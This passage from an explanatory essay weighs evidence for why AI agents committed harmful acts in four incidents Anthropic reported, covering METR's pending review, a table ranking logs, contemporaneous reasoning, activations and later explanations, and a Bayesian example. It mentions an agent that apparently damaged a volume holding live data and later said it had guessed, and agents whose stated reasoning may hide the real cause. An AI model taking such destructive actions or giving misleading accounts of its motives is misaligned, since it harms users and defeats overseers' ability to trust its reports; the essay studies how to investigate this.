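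Even with better tools, evidence that an agent represented something would not show that it acted on it. If an agent's activations showed that it had recognised a real company, an investigator could reject the claim that it hadn't. To find out whether that recognition affected its behaviour, researchers would have to strengthen or suppress it inside the model and see whether the agent acted differently. Anthropic reports no such experiment on these incidents.

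METR may be able to say more, because Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Two other METR reviews of Anthropic have appeared since September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's own report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Anthropic does the same with the incidents, readers may see METR's conclusion about motive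 but not the reasoning behind it.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the four kinds of evidence by how much each can settle about a single harmful act.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it can only suggest | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that the agent couldn't change | What the agent did and what information it received | Its goal, from what it did next | Gaps in the record |
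| Reasoning at the time | That the agent had put a plan, a rule or a risk into words before acting | Which of these caused the act | Unmentioned influences; arguments for a choice already made |
| Internal states | Very little so far | That the model represented something it didn't write | Tools that confabulate; no link to the act |
| Later explanation | Nothing by itself | Where to look in the other three | The question, the audience and habits of apology |

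Internal states may rank higher as evidence as the tools for reading them improve, since an agent would probably find it harder to disguise its activations than its text. None of the four can replace a rerun with the suspected cause changed, which tests that cause directly.

Reasoning from the time is much better evidence when it mentions a risk than when it doesn't. Take the PocketOS agent and its later claim to have guessed. If its earlier reasoning contained the words "this volume may also hold live data", the agent had considered the risk and gone ahead. If the reasoning didn't mention the risk, an investigator would learn little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent considered the risk, and that agents write such a thought down only 25% of the time (both figures are invented). The chance that it considered the risk and wrote nothing is 0.50 × 0.75, or 0.375, and the chance that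 it never considered the risk is 0.50. After finding no mention, the probability that it had considered the risk is

0.375 / (0.375 + 0.50) ≈ 0.43

Silence therefore lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%.
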